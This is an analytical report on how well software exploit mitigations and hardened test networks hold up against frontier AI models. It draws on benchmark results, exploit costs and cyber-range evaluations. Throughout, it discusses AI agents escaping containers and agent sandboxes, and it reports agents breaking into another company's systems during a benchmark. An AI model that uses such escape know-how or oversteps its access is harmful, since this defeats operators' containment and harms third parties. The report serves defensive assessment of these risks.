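Measuring from 2010 exaggerates the fall, because 2010 was the worst year in the series. Attackers exploited 18 flaws in 2015, the same number as in 2007, even though the number Microsoft patched had nearly quadrupled from 111. That is more impressive than the fall from 2010, but it may still overstate the effect of mitigations, since attackers may never have wanted to use some of the extra flaws.

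Microsoft's *When Vulnerabilities are Exploited* counts 70 remote code execution flaws that attackers exploited in 2010 and 20 in 2013. It attributes much of the fall to DEP and ASLR, but also mentions faster updating and a growing private market for exploits. The timing of the exploits helps a little in choosing between these explanations. Exploits that first appeared after a patch fell from 53 to 7, while zero-days fell only from 17 to 13. Faster updating would produce this pattern, because an exploit for a patched flaw is of little use once most machines have the patch. But mitigations would also produce it if they mainly deterred attackers with small budgets, who often wait for a patch and reverse-engineer it.

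Public exploit counts support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. In *Exploitation vs. Prevention*, Erdődi and Jøsang (2020) found that new entries in the public Exploit Database peaked at nearly 600 in December 2009 and then fell, at about the time DEP and ASLR became basic features of operating systems. They note that the fall may instead reflect exploit writers moving to the dark web. The database also includes attacks on web applications, many of which neither defence would stop.

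Comparing Windows versions gives more direct evidence. Matt Miller of Microsoft examined Windows zero-days that attackers used between 2015 and 2019. TechRadar's *Zero-day defenses are a good reason why you need the latest version* reports that only 38% of them worked against the latest version. Petri's *Research Shows Zero-Days Much Less Likely to Compromise Latest Windows OS Version* attributes about 66% of cases to mitigations, which must mean 66% of the failures, since the two figures add up to more than 100%. On that reading, mitigations in the newest version stopped about 41% of all these zero-days. The attackers might have been able to adapt their exploits to the newest version but never tried, because many of their targets ran older ones.

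By then few attackers were using such exploits. MacSurfer's *Microsoft*, which covers a 2019 talk by Miller, reports that 90% of the 2018 zero-days affecting Microsoft products appeared in targeted attacks by state espionage groups. PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*, which covers the same talk, reports that widespread attacks had become the exception and that criminals relied more on phishing and other deception. This is what one would expect if mitigations had made such exploits too expensive for ordinary criminals. But the remaining attackers still succeeded. Ben Hawkes, who led Google's Project Zero team, said in response that browser mitigations had stalled and that exploit development was ahead of them.

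Prices for exploits also rose. Schneier's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* reports that the exploit broker Zerodium raised its offer from $1.5 million to $2 million for an iPhone exploit that needs no action from the victim. A rival broker, Crowdfense, later offered $5–7 million for iPhone zero-days, according to 9to5Mac. Apple (2025) raised its own top reward from $1 million to $2 million, or more than $5 million with bonuses, and said its newer defences made working exploits harder and slower to develop. According to ForkLog, faster updates at Apple and Google also shortened the time an exploit stays useful, so a buyer who wants lasting access has to buy more often.

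These are asking prices and rewards, and they reflect demand as well as difficulty. A government that wants to read more phones will bid more even if the phones are no harder to break into. A more telling figure, from Weston's slides, is that exploits have a market value about ten times that of vulnerabilities, so buyers pay mostly for the work of turning a flaw into a reliable exploit. Mitigations make that work harder, but if a model can do it cheaply, much of the protection that came from high prices is lost.

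### The PaX developers' view

By 2001 PaX could block injected code, and the developer who later called ASLR a temporary measure expected attackers to turn to reusing existing code or changing data. ASLR was supposed to make those attacks unreliable until someone built a specific defence against each. Twelve years later the developer thought there had been little progress on those defences, and took ASLR's long survival as a sign of that failure rather than of its usefulness. In a 2011 remark quoted by isopenbsdsecu.re, the same developer said ASLR was attractive because it required so little: "when it works, we got it for free basically". When Artur Grabowski added a random offset to OpenBSD's stack in August 2001, Grabowski wrote that the change gave no "real security" but required little and raised the bar for "script-kiddies", unskilled attackers who use other people's tools.

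spender, who develops the grsecurity hardening patches for Linux, was harsher about randomising the kernel. An ordinary program can get new addresses every time it starts, but the kernel keeps the same ones until the machine reboots. The iPhone's kernel had only 8 bits of randomness. Leaks were also common, and one researcher had recently found 21 in Linux. spender predicted that for every usable flaw that gives an attacker extra privileges, there would be at least one usable leak to go with it.

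A reader called Alfredo replied that leaks are much harder to find from outside the machine, and that defence in depth means making attacks harder. spender answered that this requires "actual defense and actual depth". Kees Cook, a Google engineer working on Linux, also defended the idea, though in *Linux Kernel ASLR* (Cook, 2013) he called ASLR a "statistical defense" with somewhat more limited benefits in the kernel. In a mailing-list message, Cook (2013) explained that the kernel has one advantage. An attacker can often keep guessing against an ordinary program, because nothing watches for repeated crashes, while one wrong guess against the kernel brings the whole system down. Cook therefore thought 8 bits of randomness was enough to start with.

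The risk of a wrong guess doesn't deter an attacker who doesn't have to guess. spender (2016), in *State of the Kernel Self Protection Project*, pointed to research that had recovered the Linux kernel's secret location in about 60 milliseconds. Attacks of this kind run on the target machine, so they don't contradict Alfredo's point about attackers outside it. Kernel randomisation can protect well against outsiders but poorly against someone already running code on the machine, such as an AI agent in a container.

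### Why friction may be worth less against models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that defences which make exploitation "tedious, rather than impossible" might need re-examining. Models running at large scale get through tedious steps quickly, so mitigations that rely mainly on friction "may become considerably weaker". They expect hard barriers to remain important, such as kernel ASLR and W^X, the rule that memory may be writable or executable but not both. This is a cautious prediction from a company describing its own product. It rests on four premises, and the paper gives some evidence on each.

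Searching for flaws with an AI model is cheap. A thousand runs against OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total, or less than $20 each, and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but the total is the fairer price because nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Exploiting flaws was also quick and cheap in one case, where the model took under a day and less than $2,000 to turn known Linux flaws into full control of a machine. Expert testers said that some of the exploits it wrote in hours would have taken them weeks.

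Attempts can also run in parallel, which shortens the wait without lowering the total cost. The time saved matters when defenders are racing to install a patch. But copies of one model are likely to miss the same flaws, so the thousandth copy adds less than the first. Carlini and colleagues told each copy to concentrate on a different file, partly to avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times.

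Attackers don't need to defeat a mitigation if they can find places where it is missing. Before models, the labour of looking for those places slowed them down, but models don't get tired or bored. Carlini and colleagues let the model search files that a human might skip on the assumption that somebody must have checked them already. It found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing service that lets an attacker anywhere on the internet take complete control of the server. Stack canaries should have made the flaw hard to exploit, but the compiler had not added one to that piece of code, and FreeBSD does not randomise its kernel's location.

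The last premise is that an attacker no longer needs rare experts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take over a system remotely, left it running overnight and had a working exploit in the morning. An outsider might find this harder, since the engineers worked at the company that built the model. A month later, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) predicted that models this capable would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, and that developing exploits would then take far less expertise.

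The argument also depends on success being easy to recognise. If an expert had to read a thousand reports to find the one that mattered, expert time would still be the bottleneck. For memory flaws, automatic tools can tell real ones from imaginary ones almost perfectly. Carlini and colleagues had no equally reliable check for logic flaws, where a program does something its designers didn't intend without mishandling memory. With either kind of flaw, an agent trying to leave a sandbox can easily test whether it has succeeded by trying to reach something outside.

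### What cheap attempts do not buy

Failed attempts can give an attacker away. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one try at a real target, which is why buyers of exploits care about reliability. But attackers can make most of their failed attempts beforehand, on their own copy of the software, where no defender is watching. In one test, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time for a flaw whose publicly known exploits depended on luck. Practising on a copy helps with tedious steps, which are the same on every copy, but it doesn't reveal secrets generated separately on each machine, such as a canary or a random address. Defences that rely on these secrets should hold up better than those that rely on tedium, as long as the secrets don't leak and somebody responds to the crashes that wrong guesses cause.

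Compute costs money too. *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives Mythos's price as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Anthropic's Opus model. (A token is a short piece of text.) Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost about $10,000, and the flaw Carlini and colleagues describe from that search would probably be hard to exploit. Sums like these might put off a casual criminal but not an intelligence agency. They also don't restrain an AI agent trying to leave its container, because the operator pays for the compute and only the operator's usage limit caps what the agent can spend.

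Some defences did hold against repeated attempts. Mythos Preview found many remotely triggerable flaws in the Linux kernel, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences. The model also found a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor, or hypervisor, but could not produce a working exploit for it.

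From inside a Linux machine, however, the model took full control in nearly a dozen cases by chaining two, three or four flaws. In some of these, it used one flaw to learn the kernel's location. In another case it needed no memory flaw to learn the location, because the kernel deliberately revealed an address. These results fit the 2013 argument quite well, with Alfredo right about outsiders and spender about insiders. They also make kernel ASLR an odd example of a hard barrier, because an attacker whose code is already running on the machine needs one more flaw to get past it, and the model could often find one.

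### Cost per success

A simple formula shows why cheap attempts matter more for some defences than others. If each attempt costs *c* and independently succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected cost of one success is *c*/*p*. Of the illustrative numbers below, only the model's $20 per attempt is close to a published figure, Anthropic's cost per run on OpenBSD.

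| Attacker | Defence | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Friction | $10,000 | 50% | $20,000 |
| Model | Friction | $20 | 1% | $2,000 |
| Expert | Hard barrier | $50,000 | 5% | $1,000,000 |
| Model | Hard barrier | $20 | 0.001% | $2,000,000 |

The model fails 99 times out of 100 against the friction defence, but each success still costs a tenth as much as the expert's. Each of its attempts against the hard barrier costs 2,500 times less than the expert's, but each success costs twice as much. If the barrier has no flaw the model can find, *p*, its chance of success per attempt, is zero, and no budget is large enough for it to get through.

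But the hard barrier's advantage depends on the model's skill, which can change quickly. Halving the price of compute would reduce the last figure in the table to $1 million, while a better model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would reduce it to $20,000.

Detection changes the result for friction. If attempts must be made on a live system, and the defender notices each failure with probability *d* and then shuts the attacker out, the attacker's chance of succeeding first is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). When the defender notices one failure in ten, the expert in the first row succeeds about 91% of the time and the model in the second row about 9%. Monitoring is therefore much more effective against an attacker that relies on many attempts with a low chance of success than against one that relies on a few with a high chance, unless the former can make its failed attempts where the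 defender isn't watching.

The formula also shows how little a run of failures proves. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, 3,000 independent attempts would still all fail about 5% of the time. So 3,000 failures are reasonable evidence that the true rate is below 0.1%, which at $20 per attempt means a cost per success above $20,000. But they aren't enough to tell whether a barrier would cost $100,000 to break or couldn't be broken for any amount of money. Apple offers twenty times that $100,000 for its most valuable kind of iPhone exploit. The several thousand scans of the Linux kernel provide evidence of roughly the same strength as the 3,000 failures.

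## How much do standard mitigations still stop when a model writes the exploit?

In a controlled test from May 2026, standard mitigations stopped 71% of the exploits that the strongest model wrote successfully without them. They stopped every exploit from the four weakest models. Newer models score much higher on tests of this kind, but OpenAI's published scores for them don't show how much mitigations reduce their success.

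### The same vulnerabilities with mitigations off and on

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 real vulnerabilities that maintainers had already patched. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs such as the video library FFmpeg, 185 are in Chrome's JavaScript engine V8, and 193 are in the Linux kernel. For each vulnerability, an AI agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. The agent must turn that input into an exploit that runs code with permissions it shouldn't have. It proves it succeeded by retrieving a secret string that it couldn't otherwise read. A second AI model then checks that the agent used the intended vulnerability and not an easier one.

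Each model first got one attempt of up to two hours at every vulnerability, with mitigations off. Anthropic and OpenAI also switched off their safety filters for the researchers. With OpenAI's ordinary filters on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits, and in 88% of cases the filters blocked it before it ran any commands. The results therefore measure the models' abilities without filters rather than what an ordinary customer can get them to do.

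Wang and colleagues then had each model retry the vulnerabilities it had exploited, this time with mitigations on. For ordinary programs, these were stack canaries and address space layout randomisation (ASLR); for V8, ASLR and the heap sandbox; and for the kernel, a randomised location and a rule that keeps unprivileged programs away from some kernel features. Each cell below gives the number of working exploits with mitigations off and then on.

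| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 6% |
| Four weaker models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 | 0% |

The four weaker models are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1. The better a model was at writing exploits without mitigations, the larger the share that still worked with them. GPT-5.5 exploited about twice as many vulnerabilities as GPT-5.4 with mitigations off, but seven times as many with them on, and the two versions tested are only seven weeks apart. GPT-5.4 succeeded only three times with mitigations on, so the exact ratio is unreliable. If the pattern holds, mitigations will lose value faster than you would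 expect from the scores without them.

Mitigations protected some targets better than others. With them on, 23% of Mythos Preview's exploits for ordinary programs still worked, as did 25% for the kernel and 45% for V8. The V8 result is a little surprising, because the V8 heap sandbox is closer to a hard barrier than ASLR or canaries are. V8 did hold best against GPT-5.5, with only 11% of exploits still working. Wang and colleagues report results only with all of a target's mitigations on together, so we can't tell which of them stopped a given exploit. The kernel samples are also too small to support firm conclusions. One more working kernel exploit would have raised Mythos Preview's share from 25% to 33%.

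Chance probably explains some of the fall. A model that succeeds on one attempt may fail on the next, and the researchers retested only the vulnerabilities that the model had exploited on its first attempt. In a similar benchmark described below, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two runs out of three on the vulnerabilities it could exploit at all. If the same were true here, it would have repeated only about 105 of its 157 exploits even with mitigations off. With mitigations on, 45 worked, which is 43% of 105. On that rough estimate, mitigations stopped 57% of the exploits it would otherwise have repeated, and chance accounts for the rest of the drop.

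The two-hour limit also makes the models look weaker than they are. The two strongest ran out of time on 24% and 36% of the tasks. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after the second hour, while Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes. The models also succeeded on different vulnerabilities, so an attacker with access to several would benefit. Together, the models exploited 239 of the 898 vulnerabilities, counting the longer runs, compared with 157 for the best single model in two hours. Some of the remaining vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

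The headline figures, 157 successes for Mythos Preview and 120 for GPT-5.5, exclude exploits that used a vulnerability other than the one supplied. In total, Mythos Preview retrieved the secret string 226 times and GPT-5.5 retrieved it 210 times. Sometimes a model found a more useful flaw next to the one it was studying. In a few cases it dropped the supplied vulnerability as unusable and searched for others. An agent trying to escape its container can use any working flaw, so 226 and 210 are arguably the more relevant numbers. But the targets are old versions of software, and many of those other flaws would be fixed on an updated system.

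Mitigations also raise the cost of each working exploit. GPT-5.5's attempts cost about $35 on average, or about $31,000 for the whole benchmark, which is roughly $260 per working exploit with mitigations off. If attempts cost the same with mitigations on and only the same 21 exploits worked, each would cost about $1,500, nearly six times as much. Mythos Preview kept a larger share of its exploits, so its cost per exploit would be about three and a half times as high. Both increases are useful obstacles, but $1,500 is still much less than the cost of weeks of a specialist's time.

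None of these results cover Windows, iPhones or Android phones. Wang and colleagues also didn't switch on pointer authentication or memory tagging, so the results may not apply to the best-protected consumer devices.

### How far models get in a hardened browser engine

A second benchmark from May 2026, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), kept every mitigation on from the start. It gave models 41 known vulnerabilities, none reported before 2024, in the normal release configuration of the V8 engine. It divided exploit writing into 16 capabilities, from running the vulnerable lines of code to running code of the attacker's choice. Built-in programs check each capability and rearrange memory between checks so that an address copied from an old write-up won't work. Each model had three runs of 300 turns per vulnerability, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool.

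The table groups the capabilities into stages and counts the vulnerabilities on which each model reached a stage in at least one of its three runs.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the vulnerable code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the heap sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
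| Gained control outside the heap sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran the attacker's code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the eight publicly available models ran the attacker's code under these conditions. GPT-5.5 did so on one vulnerability when the researchers used OpenAI's coding tool instead of their own. A week later, Cheng and colleagues reported slightly higher figures: 21 vulnerabilities for Mythos Preview, after adding runs in which the test software prompted the model to keep going, and two for the next-best model on the public leaderboard.

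These figures show fairly directly how well the heap sandbox worked. Of the vulnerabilities where each model gained some control inside the sandbox, Gemini 3.1 Pro escaped on none of 16, GPT-5.5 on 2 of 13, and Mythos Preview on 21 of 35. The sandbox therefore stopped Mythos Preview only 40% of the time. Lee and Brumley's estimate that its chance of escaping is close to 1 covers only the 21 vulnerabilities where it succeeded.

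More turns probably wouldn't have helped the public models much. Their failed runs ended at widely different points rather than clustering at the 300-turn limit, so Lee and Brumley concluded that the models lacked the necessary reasoning, not the time. This fits the idea that whether a hard barrier holds depends more on the attacker's skill than on the number of attempts, so it can seem secure for a long time and then fail against a single new model.

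Mythos Preview's runs cost about $204 each, so three runs at each of 41 vulnerabilities cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 it fully exploited. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a vulnerability of this kind, which gives a rough idea of what the work is worth when people do it. In one case the model completed an attack that Lee and another exploit writer had discussed and dismissed as too complex to carry out reliably. Some defences may have seemed stronger than they are because this kind of complexity put people off.

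With mitigations on in both benchmarks, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 V8 vulnerabilities (44%) in ExploitBench but only 17 of 185 (9%) in ExploitGym. ExploitBench is easier, partly because it provides the patch, which shows exactly what was wrong, and counts the best of three runs. Its vulnerabilities also come from a public tracker of V8 exploits, while ExploitGym includes many flaws found by automated testing, some of which may be useless to an attacker. The percentage in either benchmark therefore depends as much on the choice of vulnerabilities as on the defences.

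Both benchmarks also run V8 on its own rather than in a full browser, so they leave out the sandbox that Chrome puts around a web page's process. An attacker who controls V8 in Chrome is still inside that sandbox and needs another vulnerability to reach the rest of the computer. Lee and Brumley also didn't test whether the exploits would work on slightly different versions of the software, as a real attacker would usually need them to.

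### What a score of 100% means

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model for security work. Mythos Preview's 18 out of 41, or 44%, measures something different, so the three figures together don't show steady progress.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) scores each vulnerability by how many of the 16 capabilities the model demonstrated in at least one of five attempts. Running the attacker's code earns full marks, and lesser achievements earn partial credit. The overall score is the average across all 41 vulnerabilities. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the main figure on the public leaderboard is different because it averages the capabilities across runs instead of pooling them.

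Partial credit can make a score much higher than the share of vulnerabilities a model fully exploited. A model that fully exploits 18 of the 41 vulnerabilities and demonstrates half of the capabilities on each of the other 23 would score 72%, although it ran the attacker's code on only 44%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 78.5% could mean that it fully exploited as many as 32 vulnerabilities or, in theory, none. OpenAI described Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on this benchmark while using about a third as much output, so the two probably performed at a similar level.

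A score of 100% is unambiguous, because a model can only reach it by running the attacker's code on every vulnerability. The fair comparison is therefore between Mythos Preview, which did this on 18 of 41 vulnerabilities in May, and Astra, which did it on all 41 in September, although Astra had five attempts at each and Mythos Preview had three. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

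OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because the vulnerabilities were public and Astra may have learned about them in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. An attacker targeting an outdated browser could use either. But if Astra relied on memory for many of the 41, its score is a poor guide to how it would do against a newly disclosed flaw.

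ExploitGym scores have risen too, and they are even harder to compare. OpenAI reports 42.4% for Astra, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. In the original paper, Mythos Preview had 157 successes, or 17.5%. The newer scores for Astra and Sol come from a revised set of 869 vulnerabilities, with no time limit but a cap on output. The revised version also keeps agents offline, which matters because OpenAI agents running ExploitGym broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

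Differences in set-up alone can nearly double a score. In the original paper, GPT-5.5 exploited 13.4% of the vulnerabilities, but TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber* reports OpenAI's own figure as 25.95%. That difference is about as large as the gap between Sol and Astra.

OpenAI doesn't specify whether mitigations were on for its ExploitGym scores, but they are off in the benchmark's standard setting. If OpenAI used that setting, and if 29% of Astra's exploits survived mitigations as Mythos Preview's did, Astra would have about 106 exploits that work against protected software. The trend across the earlier models suggests that Astra's share would be higher, but finding out would require a retest like the one Wang and colleagues ran in May. Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had been released by November, so even the September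 scores may understate what the best models can now do.

### Vulnerabilities too recent to remember

OpenAI tried to remove the effect of memorisation with a new test of 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. The model has to run its own code in V8 and in official releases of Chrome for Linux, which is closer to a real attack than the original benchmark. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI notes that Sol scored 11.5% in runs that hit the turn limit less often, so the limit had cut its score by about half.

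The drop from 100% to 39% reflects more than memorisation. The new test gives no credit for partial progress and uses newer versions of the software, and some of the vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit under its rules. But 39% is a much better estimate of how often Astra can exploit a newly disclosed flaw in a well-defended browser engine. Even that rate is high for defenders, because many computers go unpatched for days or weeks after a flaw becomes public.

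During this test Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. A hard barrier holds only until the attacker finds another flaw, and here a model that already had one vulnerability found more by itself. OpenAI doesn't report how often this happened, and two cases are too few to estimate a rate. But they show that a sandbox can't be considered safe just because the agent inside starts without knowing a way out.

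OpenAI's experts also gave Astra two real targets, a widely used browser and an operating system kernel, without supplying a vulnerability in either. The experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but couldn't give it ideas or steer its research. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts then found that the version they had given it lacked some of the mitigations in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours.

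In this one case, the missing mitigations delayed the model by half a day. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the finished attack escaped the browser's sandbox, the layer that ExploitGym and ExploitBench had left out, and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. In its attack on the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI has withheld the names of both products while their makers fix the flaws. It gives no cost for either attack, and 64 assistants working for 41 hours could be expensive.

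Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, bears more directly on containment. OpenAI built it from software similar to the outer parts of its own systems for running agents. It has 22 targets, and the software's maintainers knew about only one of the vulnerabilities in it.

| Type of target | Targets | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtimes, which execute an agent's code | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Parsers, which read files in various formats | 14 | 5 | 0 |
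| Proxies, which filter outgoing network traffic | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 10 | 1 |

OpenAI says it doesn't depend on these components for security, because containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines surround them. That is fair, and none of the ten successes means that an agent would have reached the internet. But many people who run agents have fewer layers than OpenAI. For someone whose only barrier is a runtime of this kind, the move from Sol to Astra raised the share of targets with a known escape from one in five to four in five.

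### Real targets graded by difficulty

ExploitGym and ExploitBench both start with a known flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* warns against confusing the ability to find vulnerabilities with the ability to exploit them, and an attacker with a zero-day needs both. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, measures both abilities together in FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that target current software and devices with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model gets a goal it can verify but no hint about where to look or how to attack.

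Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges in advance by expected difficulty.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra's successes included a zero-day in a widely used database, which let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. It also found and exploited a flaw in the JavaScript engine of a common browser. Irregular had turned off that browser's content sandbox, so a complete attack would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

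Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and neither model solved an Elite challenge. This is the best evidence in these results that strong defences still hold, but there are only seven Elite challenges. If Astra had a 35% chance of solving each one, independently of the others, it would fail all seven about 5% of the time. The result would therefore be surprising if Astra's success rate were much above a third, but it is compatible with a rate of 10% or 20%.

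The difficulty ratings may not be very reliable. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did slightly worse on Easy challenges than on Medium or Hard ones. Irregular's predictions seem to reflect what is hard for human experts, which may no longer match what is hard for a model. If so, an Elite rating is weaker evidence of how long a target will resist the next model than the name suggests.

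OpenAI reached a more alarming conclusion about hardened targets than Irregular did. Under its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had, the first of its models to do so. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".

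The two assessments may not conflict. OpenAI and Irregular tested different targets, and neither has published a definition of "hardened" that would allow a comparison. OpenAI's experts also let Astra work for more than a day with dozens of assistants. But the definition of the Critical rating requires success against "many" hardened systems, and the detailed public evidence from OpenAI's experts covers one browser and one operating system. The rating is partly a decision about caution, since it determines which safeguards OpenAI must have in place before it uses or releases a model. The public version of Astra refuses to write exploits, and all the results above come from versions without that restriction.

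## How long have hardened test networks held against models?

The best models now break into test networks almost as soon as evaluators finish building them. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that the first time it used its best-defended network, two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. But nobody was guarding it, and a set-up error gave the models a head start.

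Most of the benchmarks in the previous section test a model against one program at a time. To take over an organisation, an attacker usually has to move from machine to machine through many steps, any of which can go wrong. AISI tests how well models can do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising or measuring attacks. The table lists three ranges in the order models first completed them.

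| Range | What it simulates | Defences | First completed by | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company network | Weak, with a planted route | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Weak, with a planted route | Claude Mythos Preview, soon after | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Network of a research company | Hardened, with no planted route | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, announced December 2026 | 11 of 11 and 12 of 12 |

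### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI arranged the vulnerabilities in a chain, so there is always a route to find. The range has no defensive tools or security staff, and there is no penalty for setting off an alert.

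Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's results for the range go back to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, so the network had held against models released over nearly two years. It may have been under attack for less time than that, because AISI could have tested the older models long after they came out.

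The first success looks more sudden than the progress behind it. If each of the 32 steps had the same, independent chance of success, a model that succeeded 90% of the time at each step would complete the whole chain only 3% of the time. At 96% per step it would complete the chain 27% of the time, and at 98%, 52% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry, but this simplified calculation shows how a defence made of many steps can seem solid until shortly before it fails. The average number of steps completed gives an earlier warning than the number of completed attacks.

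Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview couldn't complete it in April, but it got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in later tests the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month as Mythos Preview, completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

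AISI concluded from its first results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It also warned that undefended ranges would soon be so easy that they couldn't be used to tell the best models apart.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network has three separately administered groups of Windows systems, for corporate, management and research use. Its protections include a dedicated workstation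 for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for attacks.

AISI did not plant a route in for the models to find. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, with no login credentials. It was told only to gain administrative control of the research systems.

| Model | Release | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
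| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, twelve successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so the model can break into this network reliably. But all twelve runs were on the same network, so we can't infer from them how often it would succeed on a different one.

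Headlines focused on the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this doesn't compare AI attackers with human ones.

The models' methods matter more than their speed for how long defences will last. AISI found that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, where a model could succeed by recognising familiar kinds of weakness. A barrier that is difficult to get past offers much less protection against a model that can do original research to find a way around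 it.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, before its release. It quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to all organisations.

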